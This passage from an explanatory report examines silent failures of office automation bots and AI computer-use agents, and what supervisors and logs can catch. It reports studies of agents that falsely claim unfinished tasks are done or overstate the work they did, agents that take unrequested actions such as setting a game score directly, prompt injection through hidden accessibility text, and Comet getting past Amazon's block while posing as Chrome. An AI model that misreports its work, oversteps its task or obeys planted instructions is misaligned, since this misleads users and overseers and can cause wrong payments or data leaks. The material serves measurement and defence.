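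The three audits examined savings, security and management. They did not set out to count wrong records, so they can't provide a rate of silent failure. Their evidence is more relevant to the "days until noticed" in the formula. At two of the three agencies, the people responsible for the bots weren't looking at the records that might have revealed a problem.

### Where the 30 to 50% figure comes from

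Articles about RPA often say that 30 to 50% of projects fail. The figure comes from *Get ready for robots* (2016), a brochure by the accounting and consulting firm EY, which says "we have seen as many as 30 to 50%" of first projects fail. EY doesn't say how many projects it looked at or what it counted as failure. The brochure says companies often call EY in after their first attempt has gone wrong, so EY will see more failures than most firms.

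The claim became firmer as people repeated it. Three years later, EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed the figure to "an EY study" and dropped the words "as many as". Cox's article for the automation company Enate, *why initial RPA projects fail… & how to succeed*, turned it into a prediction about all initial RPA projects.

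Even if the number were right, we could learn little from it about silent failure. EY lists ten common problems, including unsuitable processes, missing business cases and poorly trained developers, but not changed screens. Most of the ten are reasons why a project runs late, costs too much or loses the support of senior managers, and a project that fails in this way may never enter a wrong record.

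Surveys of satisfied customers have the opposite weakness. Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?* (2017) reported that RPA was meeting or exceeding expectations, with a figure of 90% for improved quality and accuracy. Deloitte also sells advice on automation, but the more basic problem is that a manager who hasn't noticed a silent failure will report that the bot is accurate. Neither firm's number helps much in deciding how closely to watch a bot.

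### Checking the result somewhere else

Firms can also check a bot's work through reconciliation, the accounting practice of comparing two sets of records that should agree, such as approved invoices and the payments on a bank statement. How much it catches depends on what the firm compares. In the address example, counting the records would miss the errors, because the bot copied all 400 every day. Comparing the addresses themselves each evening would find 20 mismatches on the first day, leaving the firm 20 records to correct instead of 220. For payments, comparing totals would catch one that the bot had made twice.

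A check on a bot's work has to get the data by a different route than the bot did. If a bot copies the wrong address and then reads back what it saved, the two will match. A "Saved" message confirms only that the system stored something. Many old systems that have no API can still export a nightly report, and comparing that report with the records in the system the bot copies into avoids relying on the screen. This comparison can't help when the original record was wrong, or when the bot's screen is the only place where the data appears.

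Firms that can't compare every record with its source can check a sample. Suppose a bot processes 400 records a day and a clerk checks ten of them at random. If 5% are wrong, she has about a 40% chance of finding an error each day. On average, she will find one after two and a half days, when there are about 50 wrong records. If only 0.5% are wrong, she will need about 20 days on average, but by then there will be only about 40 wrong records. A small daily sample therefore roughly limits the damage even if nobody knows the error rate in advance, provided the clerk recognises a wrong record when she sees one.

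Catching the mistake before the bot saves it is better still. Stocco and colleagues built a tool that does something close to this for web tests. It stores pictures of a test's steps while the test works, then checks each element's appearance before acting on it in a new version of the site. If something doesn't match, the tool looks for a likely replacement and reports it to a person, who can accept or reject it. It found correct repairs for 81% of the 733 breakages, clearly more than an existing tool that looked only at the page's code. This is good evidence for checking each step, though Stocco and colleagues tested the tool on websites, not office bots.

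An office bot can check that its selector matches exactly one element, that the heading above a field is the expected one, and that the customer number on the screen belongs to the record it is about to change. Before repeating a payment, it can check whether the first one went through. When a check fails, the bot should set the record aside for a person to review. If several checks fail in a row, it should stop, since the screen has probably changed.

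People will tolerate a bot that stops when it doubts a record only if it rarely stops on good ones. If it doubts 1% of good records, someone has to check four extra records a day. At 10%, there are 40, and the person checking them may start approving them without reading them. Leaving the awkward cases to people from the start should reduce the number of unnecessary stops. EY suggests automating the lowest-value 70% of a process at first, and warns that automating the remaining 30% often involves convoluted exception handling.

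The evidence for these remedies is uneven. Stocco and colleagues measured the benefit of checking each step, but none of the three audits tested reconciliation or compared bots that stop with bots that carry on. The case for reconciliation and for stopping rests mainly on arithmetic and long experience in accounting. The audits do show how such checks can fail. A list of doubtful records only helps if someone reads it, and GSA had assigned its weekly log reviews to people who couldn't open the logs.

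The person who reviews the list also has to know the work well enough to spot errors. A firm could have its staff process a few records by hand each week and compare their results with the bot's. This would maintain their skills and provide the daily sample. It would take perhaps an hour of the time the bot was meant to save.

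## Do AI agents cure silent failure or change its form?

An office bot that can't find the "Save" button stops, while an AI agent will probably see that the button now reads "Store changes" and press it. Optimists claim that this ability removes most of the bots' loud failures. It may also prevent some silent ones, since an agent that reads the labels on a form is unlikely to type a company's name into the nickname box. PromptSpy's developers apparently counted on the same ability when they used a language model to handle differences between phone makers' menus.

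Agents may carry on when they should stop. Suppose a firm asks an agent to pay an invoice that the supplier has withdrawn. A bot would fail to find the invoice and stop, and somebody would look into it. An agent may find a similar invoice from the same supplier, pay that one and report success. If agents nearly always find a way to continue, they may finish more runs than bots do but also make more wrong payments that nobody looks for. The figure to watch is therefore the share of runs that agents wrongly report as successful.

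### When the screen changes

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran each web task twice, once on an unmodified website and once after a change that a competent user could get around. They built 519 such pairs on seven websites. Some changes were ordinary faults, such as a slow connection or a temporary server error, and others were more deceptive, like a decoy record or a "Saved" message for a save that never reached the server. A run passed only if the site's stored data showed every required change and no damage to anything else.

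On the altered sites, pass rates fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points for six agents that read the page's text and structure, using models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. For people who attempted 140 of the tasks, the pass rate fell by 10.0 points on their first try and 5.7 when they repeated the task. A bot running a fixed script would presumably have failed on most of the altered sites, so the agents were an improvement on bots, but they recovered much less often than people.

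How well an agent copes with a change depends a good deal on the kind of change. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to a screen, on 207 web and phone tasks. Six ran on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8. The tests introduced 42 everyday nuisances, including pop-ups, larger text, delays and incoming phone calls. Every framework completed fewer tasks as a result, with relative losses between 13.8% and 78.6%. Changes in appearance lowered completion the least, by 16.0%, and timing problems lowered it the most, by 35.3%. The smaller loss from changes in appearance supports the most specific part of the hopeful claim, because models are better than selectors at recognising a control that looks different.

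The framework matters as well as the model. Both phone frameworks ran on GPT-5.5, and each completed 40.0% of its tasks without disturbances. But with disturbances, one completed 25.7% and the other 8.6%. That gap is only six of the 35 phone tasks.

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) explains why timing is a problem for these agents. An agent looks at the screen, thinks for several seconds and then clicks, and the screen may change in between. In one test, an agent that had to click a notification succeeded 96% of the time when the chance to click stayed open and 29% when the notification expired as usual, although it saw the same changing screen in both conditions. In another, the agent had to click a drifting balloon. It identified the balloon's position correctly, but the balloon had moved by the time it clicked. When the software refreshed the target's position just before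 the click, success rose from 0% to 100% without a faster model.

Those tasks are artificial, but an inbox that reorders itself when a message arrives creates the same problem. The web test that searched the wrong menu for a child's age on Agoda also had this problem. An agent that understands a page can still make a mistake if it acts on an outdated view of it.

The best newer models seem to cope well with unfamiliar layouts. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, includes a set of tasks on Linux desktops that few people use. Claude Opus 5 completed 74.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%, close to their results on the rest of the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 60.8%, compared with about 82% on the rest, and the small open model Qwen 3.8 27B completed only 12.7%. These comparisons are rough because the rest of the benchmark contains different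 tasks.

Most such tests use artificial or temporary changes. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that apps also differ between users in lasting ways, because each person's history and records change what they see, and it treats this problem as largely unexplored. A good result on a test account may therefore not hold on a customer's account.

Redesigned interfaces could make agents' work easier, but only if site owners cooperate. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026), researchers changed interfaces so that agents could better perceive the state of the controls, and the success rate of one open model, Qwen3-VL, rose from 13% to 31%.

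### Old instructions for a new version

Developers often give an agent notes or a recording of how someone completed a task before. In *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when this knowledge goes out of date. They compared old and new versions of 20 popular apps and found that only 44% of 176 tasks still had the same steps. The other tasks had changed, for example by gaining or losing a step, moving to a different menu or having a control renamed. When three models trained for screen use were given the correct steps for the old versions, they completed fewer tasks on the new versions than on the old ones.

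An agent with an outdated recording has much the same problem as a bot with an outdated selector, except that the agent can notice the mismatch. Han and colleagues trained models to do this by having them practise on recorded paths that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Before each action, the model had to decide whether to follow the path, use part of it or ignore it.

The new training helped with single steps. An ordinarily trained Qwen model with 8 billion parameters chose the right action 3.67 points less often when given a path with a faulty ending than when given no path. After the new training, the same kind of path raised its accuracy by 8.16 points.

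Results on whole tasks were less consistent. Averaged over correct and faulty guidance, having a path lowered a smaller Qwen model's score on the AndroidWorld benchmark by 6.8 points after ordinary training and by 2.6 after the new training. On the MobileWorld benchmark, the new training turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 7.7. Han and colleagues trained only small open models. Large commercial models may be better at spotting outdated instructions, but their own knowledge also dates from when they were trained.

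*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failure may first appear far from its cause. An agent that passed every test at release can begin to fail after an app update, even though nobody has changed the agent.

### False reports of success

Yin and colleagues tested agents on altered websites that they had built. In 75% of the six text-reading agents' classified failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Depending on the model, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed. In one such run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop. The site sent back a success response without recording the return, and the agent, as a bot would have done, finished at its fifth step without checking the order's status.

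Rates in normal use should be lower, because the researchers chose changes that would cause trouble. They included forged confirmations in 16.2% of the runs. But even if every failure in those runs ended in a false completion, about three-quarters of the false completions would have come from other kinds of change.

Three other agents, which saw only screenshots, completed far fewer tasks even on the unmodified sites. The Gemini and Opus versions also failed differently, mostly by repeating one action without progress. A person or a simple counter can detect these loops. The comparison suggests that agents' failures become harder to notice as the agents get better at operating a page, although the screenshot version of GPT-5.4 mostly declared unfinished runs complete.

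False completion also occurs on unaltered desktops. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on the model Qwen 3.7 Plus on 361 OSWorld tasks. The agent failed 71 of them and claimed success in 64 of those failures. It never used its command for declaring failure in about 9,100 calls to the model, although its written reasoning often recorded trouble. In one run it wrote that it had been going in circles, then reported that the task was done. Its claims of success were right 80.7% of the time, mainly because most runs did succeed. A weaker open agent's claims were right 44.9% of the time.

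Some of the 71 failures may have been successes. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), people checked how OSWorld's scripts had scored runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that the scripts had passed no failed runs but had rejected about 35 successful ones, including one in which the agent gave a photo a sensible name that wasn't on the script's list. If the scripts made as many such errors in the CURA runs, about half of the claims counted as false would be true, but the agent would still have admitted none of its real failures.

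Agents that work without a screen can also overstate what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewing sets of files left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and their reports on those incomplete runs were misleading 59% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 10.3% of the users' complaints analyzed about delegated work concerned agents that misreported their own actions. The fault therefore lies at least partly in the models, so a better interface alone is unlikely to remove it.

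### What a final check can catch

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one. Its chance of completing a 50-step task is:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

About 39.5 runs in 100 fail. If a final check catches 80% of the failures, about 8 failures in every 100 runs go unnoticed. The user sees only the 68 or so runs that pass the check, and nearly 12% of those are failures.

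The 80% is an assumption, but researchers have measured real checkers. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three automatic judges with human labels. Two are older judges, WebJudge and the one from the WebVoyager benchmark. The third is the paper's own Universal Verifier, which writes a list of criteria for each task and looks for the screenshots relevant to each criterion. The table applies the judges' error rates on 106 web runs to the imaginary agent.

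| Final check | Failures caught | Wrong and unnoticed, per 100 runs | Good runs rejected, per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed check | 80% | 8 | none assumed |
| WebVoyager's judge | 40% | 24 | 7 |
| WebJudge | 60% | 16 | 7 |
| Universal Verifier | 92% | 3 | 19 |

On another set of 140 runs, all three caught more of the failures, and the Universal Verifier caught 99%. But it rejected nearly a third of the real successes in both sets. A firm that used it would have to recheck many good runs, as with an overcautious bot. Giving WebVoyager's judge a newer model mostly made it stricter. On the 140 runs, the share of failures it caught rose from 55% to 90%, but the share of successes it rejected also rose, from 24% to 44%.

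People are also poor final checkers. When Rosset and colleagues showed human annotators the verifier's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

Later judges may reject fewer successful runs. The judge in *CUA-Universe* (2026) agreed with people on 97.0% of runs, and only 25 of a sample of 480 rejected runs had fully succeeded. All 480 accepted runs in the sample had at least partly succeeded, but partial success can include errors, such as one wrong amount in an expense claim.

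Real errors are not independent, because they tend to cluster in hard tasks. Suppose an agent is 99.9% reliable per step on four-fifths of its tasks and 95.4% reliable on the rest. Its average reliability per step is still 99%, but it completes about 78% of 50-step tasks, instead of the 60% it would complete if it were 99% reliable on every task. Estimates that compound the average reliability over every step will therefore often overstate the number of failures.

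Self-correction has a similar effect. If the agent notices and fixes half of its mistakes, its effective reliability rises to 99.5% per step, and it again completes about 78% of the tasks. With the same final check, the number of wrong runs that go unnoticed falls from 8 in 100 to about 4.

However, an agent will probably fix the obvious errors first, and the rest may be harder for the check to detect. If the check then catches only half of the failures, 11 runs in 100 are wrong and unnoticed. The user has more hidden errors than before, even though the agent has become much better at its job. The same can happen when the checker shares the agent's blind spots, for instance because it is the same model reading the same "Saved" message.

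### Tasks an agent should leave unfinished

When a task can't be done as the user asked, the right result is an honest refusal. Wang and colleagues counted how many steps agents spent on impossible goals, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 32.2 steps per goal, Opus 4.8 averaged 12.1 and Opus 5 averaged 9.5. This is a clear improvement across Opus versions, but Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 39.8 steps and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 17.8. The counts don't show whether an agent that gave up told the user or did something else instead.

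Recognising impossible goals is also hard for automatic judges. On this question, the best judge scored 61.9 for agreement with human labels, compared with 91.6 for a second person. The judge already labelled too few goals impossible, and it labelled even fewer when allowed to reason for longer, possibly because it found more reasons to believe the goals were achievable.

Having an agent decide whether a task is possible, as a separate step before acting, seems to work better than relying on it to stop partway through. In the CURA experiment, the system first ran a stage that could inspect files and windows but not change anything. This stage refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. The same model never declared failure after it had started clicking.

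Over-eager agents go further and do things that nobody asked for. For example, if a user asks an agent to forward an invoice that isn't in her inbox, it might write a plausible one and send that. The published cases are milder. Steelman Labs shows a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to play a game and tried to set the score directly "to be safe". When the developer Simon Willison asked Claude Fable to find the cause of a stray scrollbar, it opened a window in his everyday browser, although he hadn't asked for browser automation. The action was relevant to the task, but an everyday browser is usually logged in to its owner's accounts.

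In the experiment with altered websites, 18% of the text-reading agents' classified failures were cases where the agent made every required change but also changed something it should have left alone. Such errors are easy to miss because checking only for the requested result will not catch them.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes Anthropic's pilot tests of that model, in which some kinds of misuse occurred on a graphical interface that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Anthropic concluded that its "standard alignment training measures are likely less effective in GUI settings". The tests concerned harmful requests, so they bear on over-eagerness only indirectly, but they suggest that good habits a model learns in conversation may weaken when it operates a graphical interface.

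Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, and by extension Fable 5, behaves roughly like Opus 4.8. This comparison is too broad to show how often a model invents a missing item or changes a record it wasn't asked to change. A developer could measure both by giving the agent tasks with something missing and checking the state of the system afterwards.

### Harm from ordinary instructions

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can do harm without a malicious request. The agent may understand the user but make a mistake in carrying out the task, such as clicking the wrong control, or it may deliberately take a harmful step that the user never intended. Bots make only the first kind of error because they have no plans of their own.

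The largest test of ordinary instructions covered here is OS-Blind, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues published in April 2026. Each of its 300 tasks begins with a harmless request. The danger comes from something the agent encounters along the way, such as a phishing page, or from the result of the work, such as a forwarded document that contains passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0%, while most of the open models exceeded 90%. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run ended in harm, so the rate for a single run would be lower. Also, 38% of the tasks involve deliberate attempts to deceive the agent, through phishing pages or misleading pop-ups. The study included no Claude model newer than 4.5.

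When the Claude agents refused, they nearly always did so at the first step. Once they had started a task, they seldom reconsidered, even if the danger appeared only later. Sometimes they didn't check for danger, as when they ran a software project's setup script without reading it because the accompanying instructions seemed professional. At other times they noticed the problem and continued. Opus, for example, correctly identified a gambling site but still wrote the trading guide the user had asked for.

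One of an agent's main advantages over a bot is that it can take the purpose of a task into account, but some designs remove this advantage. In many systems, one model divides the work into small jobs and another does the clicking. A subtask such as "Type the username" looks harmless when the model isn't told whose page it is on. Ding and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 43 tasks it had earlier refused. It caused harm in 27.9% of them when given the original requests again, and in 79.1% when given the same work as a list of subtasks.

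Existing defences reduced harm but had drawbacks. A standing instruction to look for harmful actions halved Opus's harm rate on 50 tasks where it had previously caused harm every time. A monitoring system called MirrorGuard lowered one open agent's harm rate on the same tasks from 100% to 24%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks in another test.

Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Crosley's *Computer-Use Agents Overshare by Default* summarises a 2026 benchmark in which 11 of 15 leading agents leaked private information in more than half of the scenarios, for instance by carrying it into an app where it didn't belong. Everyday nuisances also make agents more likely to act unsafely. In the RealGUINoise tests, the framework running Claude Opus 4.8 avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of undisturbed runs and 78.6% of disturbed ones.

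### Which of the bots' problems agents inherit

Unlike bots, agents mostly don't depend on exact labels and positions, at least when they run on the strongest models. But they still treat what the screen shows as true. A false confirmation, or a page that changed after the software last read it, can mislead both agents and bots, so agents' work needs reconciliation as much as bots' work does.

An agent's errors can be spread through a firm's records differently from a bot's. The 220 wrong addresses that the bot copied in the earlier example all belonged to customers with two addresses, so once a clerk had found one, the firm could search for the rest. An agent's errors need not have a common cause. Wu and colleagues found that even when an agent completed a task both with and without disturbances, its two sequences of actions differed substantially. A clerk who finds one of an agent's errors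 may learn little about where the others are. The firm can still estimate the number of errors from a daily sample, but it may have to check every record to find them.

Agents also enter wrong but plausible data, which bots rarely do. When a bot copies the wrong column, the result is often odd, such as a phone number in a price field, whereas an agent's mistake tends to look reasonable, such as a payment to a real supplier for a believable amount. Checks for missing or badly formed data won't catch such errors, so the firm has to compare the record with what the user asked for.

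The rates may already be out of date. Neither the experiment with altered websites nor CURA measured false completion in GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The fall in wasted steps from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 shows that such behaviour can change within a few releases. Until someone repeats the tests on newer agents, buyers can mix a few impossible tasks into an agent's ordinary work and count how many it reports as done.

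## Can a supervisor see what the agent sees and does?

Someone watching an agent's screen can stop a mistake only if they are looking at the right moment, and the agent may have read text that never appeared on the screen. Once the agent has pressed "Save", an online shop's records will probably show that the customer did it. This weakens the case for letting agents use screens, which rests partly on the idea that anyone can watch an agent and stop it.

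### Text that only the agent receives

The accessibility tree and the picture on the screen describe the same app but rarely match exactly. Much of the difference is deliberate. For example, a shopping basket icon has no words on it, so a developer adds a label such as "Basket, three items" for screen readers to speak. An agent that reads the tree depends on that label, which sighted users never see.

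The screen can also show things that are missing from the tree. If a shop announces a delivery delay in a banner image and forgets to add a description, a customer can read the banner but an agent working from the tree can't. Someone watching the screen would naturally assume the agent had seen the warning and decided to go ahead.

Hidden text is more worrying, because an outsider may have written it. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, August 2026), a study from Radboud University, tested how easily planted text could redirect agents on Android phones. The researchers used two agent frameworks that rely mainly on the accessibility tree, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, and two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In each of 420 trials, an agent doing an ordinary task came across an instruction that its user hadn't written. Some of these instructions were visible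 on the screen and others were hidden. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the planted instruction, which in most trials was to report a harmless technical detail about the phone.

The success rate ranged from 0.150 to 0.822, depending on the framework and the model.

| Framework | Model | Attack succeeded | Agent took at least one unauthorised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | Gemma 4 31B | 0.822 | 0.889 |
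| MobileRun | Qwen3.6 35B | 0.544 | 0.561 |
| Mobile-Use | Gemma 4 31B | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Mobile-Use | Qwen3.6 35B | 0.150 | 0.275 |

These rates combine visible and hidden text, so they don't measure the danger of hidden text alone. But attacks using text absent from the screen succeeded at least some of the time in all four combinations. The comparison between frameworks is also slightly unfair to MobileRun, because its averages include an attack that worked every time and targeted a feature Mobile-Use lacks. Without that attack, MobileRun's rates would be 0.80 and about 0.49.

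The lowest rate represents six successful attacks in 40 runs. In another five runs, the agent started to follow the planted instruction but didn't finish. A user who read only the agent's final answer might never learn about those five. If she had been watching, she would probably have noticed the agent go to an unrelated part of the phone, but if the text was hidden, nothing on the screen would have explained why. A diversion within the app she had asked the agent to use would be harder to spot.

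Deivasigamani and colleagues tested two open models and none of the leading proprietary ones. The two differed so much that neither is a good guide to how Claude or GPT would behave. The researchers ran each attack only five times per configuration, and they present the rates as descriptions of these particular systems.

Giving the agent screenshots as well as the tree did not reliably protect it. In MobileRun, the success rate fell by between 7 and 27 percentage points in three of four comparisons. In the fourth it rose by 5 points, a difference of two runs in 40. This isn't surprising, since the hidden text was still in the tree. An agent that worked from screenshots alone would not receive that text. Giving up the tree may also reduce performance less than it used to, because Claude Fable 5 does well on OSWorld-Verified without one. Such an agent could still obey visible planted text,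 but a supervisor could read that text too.

A defence that discards whatever isn't on the screen would also discard the basket's label. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest that the framework track which app each piece of text came from and whether the user can see it, and check any move into another app against the original task before the agent acts. They haven't tested these defences across their benchmark.

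A supervisor needs more than a video of the screen, which won't show hidden text that misled the agent. The harness has to save what the model received and mark the parts that never appeared on screen. It should also save the time of each observation, because a click based on an outdated view of the page may make no sense to a person watching the live screen.

### Whose name goes in the log

A shop's web server typically logs each request it receives, recording the time, the sender's network address, the page or operation requested, and whether the request succeeded. The log entry usually also includes the user-agent string, a short text in which the browser identifies itself, for example as Chrome on Windows. The shop's own software may add the customer's account number and the change she made.

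None of these entries shows whether a person or a program pressed the button. As the blog Educated Guesswork explains, an agent built into a browser acts as the user, through the same links, buttons and form fields. The agent's clicks and the user's come from the same login and, if the browser runs on the user's laptop, the same network address. The user-agent string could distinguish them, but the browser's maker decides what goes into it.

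The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of what developers disclose about their agents, found no technical means by which Perplexity's Comet identifies itself to websites. Comet's requests appear to come from the user's residential IP address, and outside observers have reported that it uses the same user-agent string as Chrome.

Investigators can also examine the device, but on a phone they may find little. Leguesse, Vella and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Reducing the Forensic Footprint with Android Accessibility Attacks* that malware acting through accessibility features leaves much less forensic evidence than comparable malware that doesn't use them. An honest developer can compensate by having the agent record each of its steps. But the user or developer would hold that record, so a bank investigating a disputed payment would have to obtain it and decide whether to trust it.

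Suppose an agent orders ten lamps instead of one. The customer tells the shop that her agent made a mistake, but the shop's log shows her account, her home address and what looks like her usual browser. A dishonest customer who ordered ten lamps and changed her mind could make the same claim, and the shop would have the same log. A reliable way to tell whether the agent or the customer placed the order would help both the shop and the honest customer.

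Without it, a shop can only guess at automation from signs such as unusually regular timing. The guess may be wrong for people who operate a computer with a switch or by voice, because software issues their clicks too.

### Amazon's complaint about Comet

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about identification as well as access. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon's November 2025 complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

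A few days earlier, Amazon's lawyer had set out the history in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). According to the letter, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon put up a technical barrier. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version of Comet that got past it. The letter demands that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". This is Amazon's account, but *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also says that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

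Perplexity defended this as a principle in a blog post reproduced by Sneos (2025), writing that "your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you". It argued that the assistant uses the customer's own credentials and permissions and can't do anything she couldn't do, and that companies have no right to discriminate against people for their choice of AI. Customers do have a privacy interest, since a shop that can recognise agents learns something about its customers and might use it against them. But the same principle rules out a shop log that separates the customer's actions from the agent's, which the customer might want more than anyone when the ten lamps arrive.

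The Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity in August 2026, relying on the wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person, which Perplexity's assistant is not. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

Earlier cases gave only partial guidance. In one, the court had held a company liable after it caused messages to be sent through Facebook. In another, a district court had declined to extend the law to a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Ropes & Gray explain that Comet's assistant does more than that extension, but that the deciding fact in both cases was that the user's browser contacted the website's servers directly and the company's servers never did.

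Comet contacts a shop from the user's own device, which helped Perplexity in court but also makes Comet hard to pick out in a log. If an agent contacted the shop from its maker's servers, its requests would normally arrive from the maker's network, and the shop would have a better chance of recognising them. Ropes & Gray advise developers that they are less likely to have trouble with this law if the user's device remains the point of contact. That is sensible legal advice, but developers who follow it will tend to build agents that a shop can't tell from its customers.

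The judges kept the ruling narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog where McCarthy wrote, asks in a comment on the same page what this means for Perplexity's users. A shop that wanted to enforce its terms of service against individual customers would first have to find out which of them had used an agent, and its logs may not show this.

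According to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), the March injunction that the court overturned never took effect because the courts had suspended it during the appeal. Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused in September, and the case went back to the district court.

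Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. Constantin reports that the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement was about which computers contacted Amazon, it concerned the fact that decided the appeal. No court had ruled on the merits by then.

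Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, and one of its complaints was that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon evidently had some other way to recognise it. A shop may therefore be able to detect one well-known agent by its own methods, but a record of who or what placed each order would be much more useful.

### How an agent could identify itself

Amazon made the simplest proposal, that the agent should give its own name in the user-agent string. This takes almost no effort. However, anyone can write anything in that string, so Comet could use Chrome's name, and a criminal's software could use Comet's.

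Signed requests are harder to fake. The agent's maker creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, and if the signature also covers the time, an eavesdropper can't reuse an old one. Internet engineers have been working on such a scheme, called Web Bot Auth.

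Signing is straightforward when the agent runs on its maker's servers but harder when it runs inside the user's own browser. If every copy of the browser contains the same secret key, someone will eventually extract it, so each copy needs its own key or has to ask the maker's server for a signature. The user also shares the browser with the agent and may take over halfway through a task. The browser would have to sign only the requests that the agent caused, even though web pages send many requests that neither the user nor the agent asked for.

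A valid signature shows which company's software sent a request, but not whether the user wanted the action. If planted text redirected the agent, the agent would still sign the resulting request.

The log would record more if the agent had its own account. The shop could let a customer create a second login for her agent, linked to her account but with fewer powers, much as some banks let a business owner give an employee a card with a spending limit. The log would then show that a particular agent changed the address on behalf of a particular customer. She could cancel the agent's login without changing her password. She also wouldn't need to give the agent her password, which would leave Amazon and Meta with less to disagree about. Amazon says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse keeps them in secure storage and uses them without seeing them.

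A log has to identify both the agent and the person it works for. Before Comet, Perplexity had a feature called "Buy with Pro", which according to Kaba's letter placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon complained that customers could have trouble returning purchases, presumably because Amazon's records showed Perplexity as the buyer. The US housing department's bot caused a similar problem when it searched a database under a machine's identity.

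All this requires websites to cooperate. A small shop that has never built an API is unlikely to build a system of agent accounts, and agents most need to work through the screen on sites like these. Agents also have little reason to identify themselves to a site that will respond by blocking them.

### Whether people notice errors

Watching an agent is dull because it usually does the right thing. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half hour, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. GPT-6 Astra's average task on OSWorld 2.0 takes more than half an hour, so a supervisor could start missing errors before the task ends.

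*Cloak and Dagger* and Rosset and colleagues' study give some idea of what people overlook, although neither tested people supervising a live agent. The phone users in *Cloak and Dagger* suspected nothing, but nobody had asked them to look for trouble, so a warned supervisor might do better. The mistakes made by Rosset and colleagues' annotators are more worrying, because the annotators were judging finished runs and finding errors was their whole task. Some may have deferred to the automatic verifier when they changed their verdicts, but most of the changes probably reflect real errors they had missed. A user who has the agent's window open beside her email will probably miss more than the annotators did.

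Approval prompts are meant to ask for attention only when it matters, and their success depends on how often they appear. Suppose an agent asks for approval 20 times a working day and one request in 100 is wrong, which is about one a week. If after a month the user properly reads only a quarter of the requests, she will let through roughly three in four of the wrong ones, however good her judgement when she does read. An agent that asked only before payments, messages and deletions might ask four times a day, and she might read all four. But she would have no chance to catch a wrong address that the agent saved without asking.

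Most approval prompts contain the agent's own description of what it is about to do, which may be wrong. If the agent has confused the home address with the work address, it may ask "Update your home address?" while it has the work address open, and even a careful user will approve. She could catch the mistake if the prompt showed the relevant part of the page, with the old and new values side by side.

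Even an attentive person can't keep up with an agent that runs many clicks from one short program, or follow an agent that bypasses the screen and contacts a site's server directly.

### What a screen recording keeps

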